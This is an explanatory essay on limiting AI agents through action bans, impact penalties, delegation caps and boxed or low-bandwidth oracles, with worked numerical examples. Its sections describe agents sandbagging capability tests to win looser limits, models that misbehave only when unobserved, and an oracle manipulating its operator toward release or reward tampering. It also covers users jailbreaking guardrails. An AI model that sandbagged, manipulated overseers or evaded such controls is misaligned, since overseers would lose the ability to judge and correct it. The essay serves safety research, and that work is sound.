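# Restricting an AI agent's options: safety gained and usefulness lost

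## Removing actions and penalizing effects: the terms and the question

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that moves boxes, a program that plays chess, or a language model with access to someone's email and calendar. Its designers can rarely write down everything they want from it, so they look for safeguards that still work when the goal is slightly wrong. One safeguard is to give the agent fewer things it can do, for example by withholding permission to delete files. Another leaves the actions in place but lowers the agent's score when it changes the world too much or gains too much control over it. Both safeguards often reduce the amount of useful work the agent can do.

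### An agent that chooses step by step

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. In this example, a *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including whether the vase is whole. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a state, such as a step to the left, and *transition probabilities* give the chance that the action leads to each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step, here 1 for arriving with the box and 0 otherwise.

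The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses as well as possible from then on. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

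Suppose the path through the vase takes four steps, the path around it takes six, and γ is 0.9. Heading for the vase then has a Q-value of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and going around it has a Q-value of 0.9⁶, about 0.53, so a robot that maximizes this reward breaks the vase.

A designer can set limits on single actions (no pushing), on plans (no route through the middle of the room) or on outcomes (no broken vase). A plan is a sequence of actions, or a policy that also specifies what to do if something unexpected happens. An outcome is a state that a plan leads to, and many plans can lead to the same outcome. People mostly care about outcomes, but most of the things they can switch off are actions. Economists' models tend to list a handful of "actions", though one such action can stand for a whole trajectory through a Markov decision process (MDP), as Bergemann, Koh and Morris note in *Mechanism Design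 for Alignment and Control* (2026).

Removing an action can eliminate most of an agent's possible action sequences without changing which states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave their simulated agents four moves and a no-op, and at most 20 steps. That allows up to 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion. Removing the no-op leaves 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion, which eliminates almost 99 percent of the sequences. On a grid where nothing else moves, the agent can still reach every square it could reach before.

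### Side effects, power and a wrong objective

A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. Amodei and colleagues traced side effects to what an objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will accept any amount of damage to the rest of the room for the smallest gain in speed. A designer who thinks of a vase in the room can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people prefer.

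Not all irreversible changes are side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette, but can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes a little longer.

Language-model agents have side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change outside that list. For example, one kind of task asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the unauthorized change was a comment on the linked internal ticket.

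Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent still contained an unauthorized change. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the goal counted as met whatever the model did. On clear requests, the share was 4.1 percent. The benchmark also counts breaches of permission without weighing the harm. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6 and 88.1 percent of runs), while DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent, so a model can have fewer side effects without meeting the goal less often.

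*Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, for example by staying switched on, collecting resources or information, or keeping options open. The worry is that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to do this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to make this claim precise and found some truth in it, but limited predictive value, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe. It argues that no known case of an agent learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree of error this conclusion requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems.

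Side effects and power become hazards when an agent has a *misspecified objective*, one that differs from what the designer wants. If the agent had the designer's own objective, neither would matter much, because it would avoid the vase without being told and use any power it gained for the right ends. Turner and colleagues describe design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does with it, and correct the reward. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm in this game. A robot that breaks expensive equipment makes the right goal unachievable before anyone can correct the reward, and a robot that hides from its operators prevents them from correcting it at all.

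### Bans and penalties

*Structural restriction* removes or blocks actions so that the agent cannot take them, whatever it wants. Bergemann and colleagues give the everyday case of a user deciding which permissions an AI system gets on a computer. An *impact penalty* leaves every action available and lowers the reward instead. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

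r − λ · d(s′, b)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and b is the *baseline*, for instance the state that the no-op would have led to. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much that distance counts. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break the design into a default world, a measure of impact and a model for predicting what an action will do. The two main approaches that Turner and Multicore list in *Impact Regularization*, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), both measure impact by what the agent remains able to do.

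Krakovna and colleagues preferred penalties because a large enough reward can outweigh them. A rule never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving two steps by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. If the vase breaks at the second step, a penalty p for breaking it is discounted to 0.81p, so the detour is better once p exceeds about 0.15.

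A ban is equivalent to an infinite penalty. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick chess moves from a list. A move on the list earns its ordinary reward, while a move off the list earns a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. If the penalty is finite, moves off the list still have some value and could in principle be the best choice. As the penalty goes to infinity, the best policy gives them probability zero, as if they had been deleted. Similarly, in economic theory, *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) defines an excluded action as one that gives the agent a utility of minus infinity.

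The equivalence holds for an ideal agent facing an infinite penalty, but designers work with finite ones. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argued that blocking an action can work better than penalizing it heavily, because a larger reward later can outweigh the penalty. They were discussing reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward, and added that errors in the agent's model of the world could make the problem worse. In the robot example, if the prize for crossing the room rises from 1 to 100, the penalty needed to protect the vase rises from about 0.15 to about 15. A penalty of 1, which looked ample at the original prize, would then be too small, whereas preventing the robot from entering the vase's square would protect the vase at any prize.

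A theorem limits this argument. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) showed that some finite penalty, and any larger one, produces the same behaviour as a hard constraint, assuming that rewards are bounded and that failure arrives within a fixed number of steps T once it has become unavoidable. That penalty is difficult to find. Its size grows with 1/γᵀ, so with γ at 0.9, a penalty for failure 50 steps away must be almost 200 times as large as one for immediate failure. It also depends on how much reward is available, and an agent that has found a loophole can get more than its designer expected. The argument of Leike and colleagues therefore still applies when designers don't know enough to set the penalty, but if they did, a penalty would be sufficient.

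The theorem also covers only designers who want no failures at all. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example for a designer who would tolerate a small rate of failure. In it, only one penalty makes the tolerated rate optimal, and that penalty makes every other rate, from never failing to always failing, equally good.

Bans and penalties also differ in training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports experiments in which removing invalid actions kept working as their number grew, while agents that had to learn from a negative reward sometimes struggled to find any reward. Some apparent bans are actually penalties. The list of moves that Zhang and colleagues used is in the model's instructions, so the model can still name a move that is not on it. The restriction is structural only if software refuses such moves.

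Blocking actions requires someone to understand which ones can lead to unacceptable outcomes, a drawback that Leike and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested that other AI agents might help people with this. Turner and colleagues chose penalties because they did not want to assume that designers can specify every relevant constraint.

### Five plans

Suppose a company tells a software assistant to free as much disk space as it can. The assistant has five plans, and its objective measures only the gigabytes freed.

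| Plan | Agent's score (gigabytes freed) | True value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A. Empty the trash folder | 10 | 2 |
| B. Delete duplicate files | 30 | 5 |
| C. Move finished projects to an archive | 60 | 9 |
| D. Delete everything older than a year | 80 | −5 |
| E. Delete the backups | 100 | −40 |

With all five plans available, the assistant picks E, and the company loses 40. Without E, it picks D, and the company loses 5. Without D and E, it picks C, the best plan, and the company gains 9. If the company removes C too, the assistant picks B, and the gain drops to 5. Removing D alone changes nothing, because the assistant would have picked E anyway.

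Now suppose the company's values rise with the score and are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, perhaps because the backups are copies of other backups. The assistant still picks E, now worth 20, and no shorter list can improve on that. From any list, the agent takes the plan with the highest score. If the two rankings agree, that plan also has the highest value on the list. If V is the designer's value, its maximum over any subset M of the full set P is at most its maximum over P. The same result holds whenever the agent's first choice from the full list is also the designer's, even if the rankings differ elsewhere. If the designer values some other plan more, a shorter list can always help, because it could contain only that plan.

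A company that knew the right-hand column would order plan C. The company leaves the choice open because the assistant may know something it does not. Say the archive is full one day in ten, and on those days plan C frees nothing and is worth nothing. An assistant confined to C then earns the company 8.1 on average. An assistant that may also choose A or B switches to B on those days and earns 8.6 on average. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study this trade-off in general in *Simple Delegated Choice*. In their model, the agent sees what each action is worth, while the designer knows only how strongly the agent is biased for or against each action and has to fix the list of allowed actions beforehand.

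Leaving every choice open to an agent requires a great deal of trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about the available acts, that a designer who would value the agent's judgement in every possible decision must come to share its preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Restricting the agent's options lets people use agents that fall short of that standard.

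Outside a five-plan example, a designer can't look up in a table what a restraint will do. The restraint may remove useful work along with the danger, as when the company removed plan C and lost 4 points of value, and this loss has to be measured by the designer's own aims. The agent may also still be able to reach the blocked outcome. An assistant without the delete command could overwrite the backups with empty files, so we need to know how often a capable planner finds such a route. The number of options doesn't determine the risk by itself. A list with only plan E on it is as bad as the full list of five, while a list of four, A to D, loses the company just 5. Of the 31 lists that the company could draw up, 16 contain E and end in the loss of 40. We still need to know how the risk changes with the length of the list when nobody knows beforehand which plan is E.

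## A delegate with a cap on its permitted actions

The company in the disk-space example had to draw up its list of plans before anyone knew whether the archive was full. Economists have studied choices like this as *delegation* since the late 1970s. A *principal* needs a decision, and an *agent* knows something relevant that the principal can't observe, but their aims differ somewhat. The principal can't tie the agent's pay to its decision and can only choose which actions to permit. The agent then takes the permitted action it likes best.

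Bengt Holmström set out the problem in work from 1977 onwards, including *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). Much of the later research is about when the best permitted set is an interval, meaning every action between a floor and a ceiling. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions for this and shows that they hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) describes how economists have used such results to explain why managers have spending caps and regulators set price ceilings.

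*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) connects this research to AI systems. An agent that knows more than its principal is useful only if it is free enough to act on what it knows, but the same freedom causes trouble when its goals are wrong.

### The best cap

Bergemann and colleagues built a small model of this trade-off for an AI agent. Suppose a company lets the agent decide how much to spend on a project. The right amount θ, called the *state*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and only the agent sees it. If the agent spends a, the company loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent aims to spend θ + b, where b is its *bias* towards spending.

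With no cap, the agent overspends by b in every state and the company loses b², which is 0.0625 at b = 0.25. Without the agent, the company could always spend 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. An agent with full discretion is therefore better than no agent only when b is below about 0.29.

Now the company sets a cap ā. The agent spends θ + b when the cap allows it and ā otherwise. For a cap above b, the average loss is

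L(ā) = b²(ā − b) + [b³ + (1 − ā)³]/3

The first term covers the states below ā − b, where the agent still overspends by b. The second covers the higher states, where the agent spends ā. The derivative of L is b² − (1 − ā)², which is zero when 1 − ā = b, so the best cap is 1 − b. The loss under this cap is b² − (4/3)b³.

We can also see this without calculus. Lowering the cap slightly reduces spending in every state where the cap binds. This helps when θ is between ā − b and ā, because the agent was spending too much. It hurts when θ is between ā and 1, because those projects need more than the cap allows. These ranges have lengths b and 1 − ā, and the gains and losses balance when the lengths are equal.

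At b = 0.25 the best cap is 0.75, which reduces the loss by a third, from 0.0625 to 0.0417. All of the improvement comes from projects that need more than half a million. For smaller projects the cap never binds, and the agent still overspends by 0.25. For larger ones the error is at most 0.25, so no project is worse off than under full discretion. A tighter cap would make some projects worse off, because one that needs the full million would fall short by more than 0.25.

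The same cap makes an unbiased agent less useful. The agent would make no errors without the cap, but with it the agent underfunds every project that needs more than 0.75, and the company loses 0.25³/3, or 0.0052. That is a quarter of the 0.0208 that the cap saves with the biased agent. The cap is therefore better than no cap if the company sees more than a one-in-five chance that the bias is 0.25 rather than 0.

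| Agent's bias | No cap | Cap at 0.75 | Best cap for that bias | No agent, always spend 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0052 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1094 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5. Without a cap, this agent would spend at least 0.5 in every state, so under the cap it always spends exactly 0.5. The cap prevents the damage, but it also keeps the agent from using its information, so the company does no better than it would without an agent.

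A cap can help even if it doesn't fit the bias exactly. Comparing L with b² shows that a cap designed for one bias lowers the loss whenever the true bias is more than half the bias it was designed for. The cap of 0.75 therefore lowers the loss for any bias above 0.125 and raises it for any bias below that.

### When the company is unsure of the bias

A company usually has only a rough idea of its agent's bias. In a second version of the model, Bergemann and colleagues treat the bias as random, with mean m and variance v. The best cap is then 1 − √(m² + v), provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap. This follows from the derivative above once b² is replaced by its average, m² + v. The cap gets tighter as the variance grows because losses grow with the square of the error, so the company loses more from an agent that is worse than average than it gains from one that is better.

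For example, a company that knows the bias is 0.25 sets the cap at 0.75 and loses 0.0417. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the average is still 0.25, but the best cap falls to about 0.65 and the loss rises to 0.0539.

Asking the agent about its bias doesn't help. The company would give a tighter cap to an agent that admitted to a larger bias, so a biased agent would understate its bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, letting the agent choose from a menu of permitted sets never does better than the single cap.

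Uncertainty about the agent's bias tightens the cap, but it doesn't always increase the company's loss. If the bias is known to be 0.4, the company loses 0.0747 under the best cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the company loses slightly less, 0.0726, because the cap already restrains the worse agent and the better agent makes good use of its remaining freedom. Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability" and conclude that more of it can hurt when the average bias is high. Their conclusion is about training methods that produce more or less varied agents. A company can still gain from inspecting the agent it has. If it could find out whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5, it could set the cap accordingly and lower its average loss to 0.0687.

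All these numbers are for a company that knows how often each state occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and wants the smallest possible loss in the worst state. It shows that no fixed set of permitted actions does better than full discretion for biases up to 0.5. If the agent's choice responds to the state at all, then in some state the agent takes exactly the action it wants and overshoots by its full bias. The cap of 0.75 has a worst-case loss of 0.0625, the same as full discretion.

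Choosing the permitted set at random reduces the worst-case expected loss. For a bias of 0.5, He and colleagues consider a principal who fixes the action at 0.25 with probability one-third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This lowers the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The gain is much smaller at a bias of 0.25, where, by their formula, even the best random rule only lowers it from 0.0625 to about 0.0594. Most of a cap's benefit at moderate bias therefore depends on knowing which situations the agent will meet.

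### Caps that depend on test results

AI companies test their models before release and choose safeguards based partly on the results. Bergemann and colleagues asked how a cap should depend on a capability test if the agent can choose how well to do. In their model, an agent's capability is the highest action it can carry out, and each level of capability comes with a known bias. An agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't pass a test beyond its capability.

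Suppose the company's agent is equally likely to be a weaker one with a bias of 0.1 or a stronger one with a bias of 0.4, and both can spend at least 0.95. If the company knew which one it had, it would cap the weaker agent at 0.9 and the stronger at 0.6, for an average loss of 0.0417. But if it announces a cap of 0.9 for low test scores and 0.6 for high ones, the stronger agent deliberately scores low and gets the 0.9 cap too, which raises the average loss to 0.0552. If the company instead ignores the test and caps both agents at about 0.71, the average loss is 0.0468.

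In general, agents take the test honestly only if the cap never gets tighter as the score rises. When bias increases with capability, the company would prefer to tighten the cap as scores rise, but the best it can do is give every agent the same cap, so testing adds nothing. When bias decreases with capability, this conflict disappears because the company wants looser caps for higher scorers. For example, if the stronger agent has a bias of 0.1 and the weaker one 0.4, the company can set the cap at 0.9 for high scorers and 0.6 for low scorers. The stronger agent has no reason to fail on purpose, the weaker one can't pass, and the company does as well as if it knew each agent's type. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the best schedule gives agents of intermediate capability the same cap and loosens it for those that prove they are very capable.

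This matters in practice only if models adjust their scores according to the consequences. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of the capability. They add that the problem can arise even if a model doesn't understand the situation. If developers retrain or remove models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

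The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Bergemann and colleagues quote require more assurance of safety as measured capability rises. In the model, this creates an incentive to sandbag only if the extra safeguards prevent the AI from doing something it wants to do. The model also doesn't show whether bias rises or falls with capability in real systems, and the value of fitted caps depends on this. If bias rises, better tests could make fitted caps useful, because a capable agent can't pass for a weak one when the developer can detect deliberate failure. One way to detect it is to add small amounts of noise to the AI model and check whether its performance improves.

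### An agent that has to find things out

So far the agent has known the state from the start. Restrictions work differently when the agent has to make an effort to learn it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that wants the right decision as much as the principal does but has to do all the work of learning the state, so it learns less than the principal would like. In the paper's model, exactly one action is right in each state, and all mistakes are equally bad.

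Ilinov and colleagues prove that no restriction the principal places on the agent's actions does better than leaving every action open. This includes banning the action that looks best beforehand so that the agent can't choose it without investigating. Suppose three treatments have a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of being the right one for a patient. If the agent can't use the first, it will be right at most half the time, even if it learns which treatment is right. With all three available, it would be right half the time by choosing the first without learning anything.

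Ilinov and colleagues recount that Szalay, and later Ball and Gao, found the opposite in models with a safe action, one that looks best in advance but is not best once the facts are known. Banning the safe action can make the agent work harder, because it then has a reason to find out which of the riskier actions is right. But the principal has to be sure that the banned action is rarely the right one.

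Choosing a different agent can work where a restriction fails. In a two-action version of the model by Ilinov and colleagues, a principal who is 70 percent sure which action is right does best with an agent who is only about 60 percent sure, because that agent investigates more. The model leaves out the main reason for restricting an AI agent, which is that the agent may pursue the wrong outcome. The model applies most directly to an assistant that has the right aims but checks too little.

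### Users who misdescribe what they want

In the models above, the agent may mislead the principal, but limits on an agent can also lead its user to mislead it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies automated agents that act on users' descriptions of their wishes, such as programs that bid for advertising space. A *guardrail* in this model is a rule that replaces the agent's chosen action with another that the user could already have obtained by describing their wishes differently.

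Dube first shows that the most a user can gain by giving a false description is the difference between two payoffs: the best that any description could produce and the one that the honest description produces. From this follows what Dube calls a trilemma. If exactly one of the actions that the user could originally obtain is best for the user, no guardrail can have all three of these properties:

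- It is *binding*, so that an honest description doesn't produce that best action.
- It is *truthful*, so that no other description gives the user a better result than the honest one.
- It is *capability-preserving*, so that some description still produces the best action.

The proof is that if some description produces the best action and the honest one doesn't, the user gains by giving the dishonest one, so the guardrail is not truthful.

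Dube tested this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose an item is worth 200 to the user and the only rival bids a random amount between 0 and 300. The user's best bid is 100, with an expected profit of 33.3. The guardrail reduces any bid above 40 to 40 plus 40 percent of the excess, so an honest user's bid of 100 becomes 64 and the expected profit falls to 29.0. If the user instead claims the item is worth 380, the agent bids 190, which the guardrail reduces to the optimal 100. A hard limit of 40 removes the incentive to exaggerate, because no claim can raise the bid above 40, but it also reduces the expected profit to 21.3.

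Dube ran the auction with 25 language models from five providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. With the soft guardrail, users of every model could gain by exaggerating, typically by claiming about 1.8 times the true value. With the hard limit, users gained nothing by exaggerating with any model, but their expected profit was on average 16.2 lower than with the best bid. In another test, five of the models chose from a menu of four permitted bids, and honest descriptions became optimal for four of the five. The menu always included the best bid, so this test doesn't show that a menu can exclude the best action without reducing users' expected profit.

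The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. Under them, a guardrail that changes nothing counts as binding if the agent was already missing the best action. "Best" also means best for the user, and a safety rule may exist precisely to keep users from getting that action. The designer should then want to give up the third property and use a hard limit. The trilemma is more of a problem for rules that change what an agent does on an honest request but leave the same result available to anyone who rewords it. Dube suggests that this is part of the incentive behind *jailbreaking*, in which users word requests to get around a model's safety training. The experiment used a bidding rule that Dube imposed, so it tests the incentive and not the safety training of any real model.

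### From one number to real actions

Bergemann and colleagues model an action as a single number and assume that the agent always errs in the same direction. They describe the setting as oversimplified and suggest that the cap could represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. The results apply best to quantities such as the size of a purchase or the dose of a drug, where the designer knows which direction is dangerous.

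If the company doesn't know whether the agent will overspend or underspend, a cap alone may do nothing. An agent that aims 0.25 below the right amount never exceeds a cap of 0.75, and the company still loses 0.0625. Adding a floor of 0.25 limits spending to between 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.0417 whether the agent aims 0.25 too high or too low. With an unbiased agent, the loss from the restriction doubles to 0.0104, because the agent now also overspends on the smallest projects.

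Agents usually make more than one decision, and limiting each one separately can waste what the agent knows. Kleiner studied an agent that makes two independent decisions with the same bias in both. With separate limits, an agent whose bias is 0.5 or more is useless, as before. But the principal can fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent choose how to divide it. Suppose the company gives the agent exactly 1 million dollars for two projects, each of which needs a random amount between 0 and 1 million. The agent would like to overspend equally on both, so its bias no longer affects the split, and it gives more to the project that needs more. However large the shared bias is, the company's total loss is 0.0833, compared with 0.1667 if it always spent half a million on each. An agent that favoured one project over the other would still distort the split.

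Even in this simple setting, Kleiner finds that the best permitted set has a curved boundary when the shared bias is below 0.5. How much the agent must give up on one project to spend more on the other depends on how much it is already spending, so a limit on total spending is no longer the best rule.

The advantage of linking decisions also depends on knowing how the two needs are related. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) shows that a principal who knows nothing about this relationship and guards against the worst case does best by applying the same rule to each decision separately, provided that each party's ideal action depends on the state in the same way for both decisions. In the worst case, both projects always need the same amount, so moving money between them gains nothing.

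Many of an AI agent's possible actions have no natural order. Deleting the backups, for example, isn't a larger version of emptying the trash. A designer can still cap something measurable, such as the space freed. A limit of 60 gigabytes would have led the disk-space assistant to archive the finished projects, the best of its five plans. But this would have worked only because the two harmful plans freed the most space. If deleting the backups had freed 60 gigabytes and archiving 55, the same limit would have let the assistant delete the backups. The model's squared loss also makes harm grow smoothly with the size of the error, which leaves out sudden losses like the 40 from deleting the backups. If harm jumps like this just above a certain action, a cap below the jump can be worthwhile even for an agent with almost no bias.

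The model also takes the range of situations as given. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* points out that an agent with more abilities may face decisions its principal would not have faced, such as those in high-stakes automated negotiations. A cap that suits the principal's usual decisions may be too loose for these.

Finally, an action and its outcome are the same thing in the model, so an agent that isn't permitted to spend 0.9 million can't spend it. A real purchasing agent with a limit of 0.75 million per order could spend 0.9 million by placing two orders, unless the limit applies to the total.

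## A question-answering system confined to a room or a short list of answers

An agent with a spending cap still acts directly on the world. A stricter design lets the AI only answer questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. Researchers call such a system an *oracle*. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed oracles as a way to use an AI that is more intelligent than people and may have flawed goals. They found that even an AI this limited would be hard to control.

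A confined question-answering system, or oracle, can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model this with a small Markov decision process. The oracle chooses one output from a set that includes e, an answer that would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Release earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximizes reward chooses e, even if engineers have sealed the computer perfectly. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case and don't claim that such an answer exists for every oracle. Designers can respond by deleting e from the possible outputs or by making it worth nothing to the oracle.

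### Ten bits

People write a list of permitted answers in advance, and the question-answering system, or oracle, picks one. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this a *low-bandwidth oracle*. Its choice from a list of N answers carries at most log₂ N bits, where one *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Permitted answers | Most bits per answer | Time to check every answer, at a minute each |
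|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 32 | 5 | 32 minutes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 17 hours |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 2 years |

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers people must check. When the list is too long to check, they could instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. This takes less work, but its safety depends on the estimate.

A short list of answers makes an oracle less useful mainly because the oracle can't propose anything that isn't on the list. Ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand stocks, diagnoses or grant applications, but not to describe most new things. Describing a protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, takes 432 bits, and a useful computer program usually takes far more. With ten bits, the oracle could pick the best of 1,024 proteins that people had already designed, but it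 couldn't propose another one.

People can reward such an oracle after they see what happens. For a list of N stocks, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (N − r)/(N − 1), where r is the chosen stock's rank over the following week. The oracle gets 1 for choosing the best stock and 0 for choosing the worst. A research project is harder to judge alone, so they suggest funding the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle for the difference in their results.

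Asking several short questions can get around the limit on answer length, but it can also remove the protection that the limit provides. Suppose people trust only messages of up to 5 bits, and their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has 32 permitted answers, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. The arrangement is safe if people can verify and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions creates the same problem, so its reward has to depend on the next answer alone.

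Limiting an oracle's answers to a few bits doesn't limit how much harm an answer can do. A one-bit answer can cause a missile launch if a government has decided to launch whenever the oracle answers yes. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where giving an answer can make it come true. For example, a stock that the oracle names may rise because investors then buy it, and the oracle earns the same reward whether it predicted the rise or caused it.

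### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, leaves answers free in length but makes influence worthless. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the computer hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

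R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in this way. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and publication raises the actual profit to 7.8. An oracle optimized for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

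The counterfactual oracle's published predictions are therefore wrong whenever publishing them changes the outcome. For some questions people want this, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes to prevent whatever the oracle predicts. The design also limits what people can ask. A machine has to be able to score the hidden answers, so people can ask whether a treatment works only if they will test it even when they can't see the prediction. When an answer stays hidden, they also can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only in the model that the oracle uses for planning.

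### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that can write freely and whose answers people do read. They call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It learns from rewards, and an ordinary agent of this kind has a reason to seek power, because with enough power it could take control of whatever delivers its reward. BoMAI works in *episodes*:

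1. An operator starts an episode in a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
3. An operator who wants to leave early presses a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining round.
4. The operator leaves with whatever the agent has written. Another episode begins only when an operator starts one.

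The agent chooses its text to maximize the reward for the current episode only. The operator gives all of that reward before the door opens, and nothing the agent writes can affect the outside world until then, so gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward.

Confining the agent to a room limits it to sending text to one operator, but can't prevent that operator from carrying out a plan later. A short horizon removes the agent's motive to propose such a plan. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per episode, while a manipulative message earns only 0.5 in the current episode but persuades the operator to go out and rig the reward at 1 for the next ten. An agent that adds up all eleven episodes prefers manipulation, by 10.5 to 8.8, while an agent in the same room that counts only the current episode prefers honest work, by 0.8 to 0.5.

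A short horizon wouldn't be enough without the room, because the same agent with an internet connection might be able to seize control of its reward before the episode ended. The room ensures that any effect on the outside world comes too late to affect the episode's reward.

### The theorem and its assumptions

BoMAI has to learn these facts. It starts with a huge collection of possible models of the world, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as it gains experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The agent is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more, and the chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

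The agent could still learn the wrong model of its reward. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all of the agent's experience. But an agent that believes the second model has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would change the stored number.

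Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing memory. They multiply a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra cell of memory it uses during an episode. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. A model that includes tampering should need more memory, because it has to keep track of outside events before the door opens, whereas a model in which the operator's typing sets the reward doesn't have to update the outside world until then.

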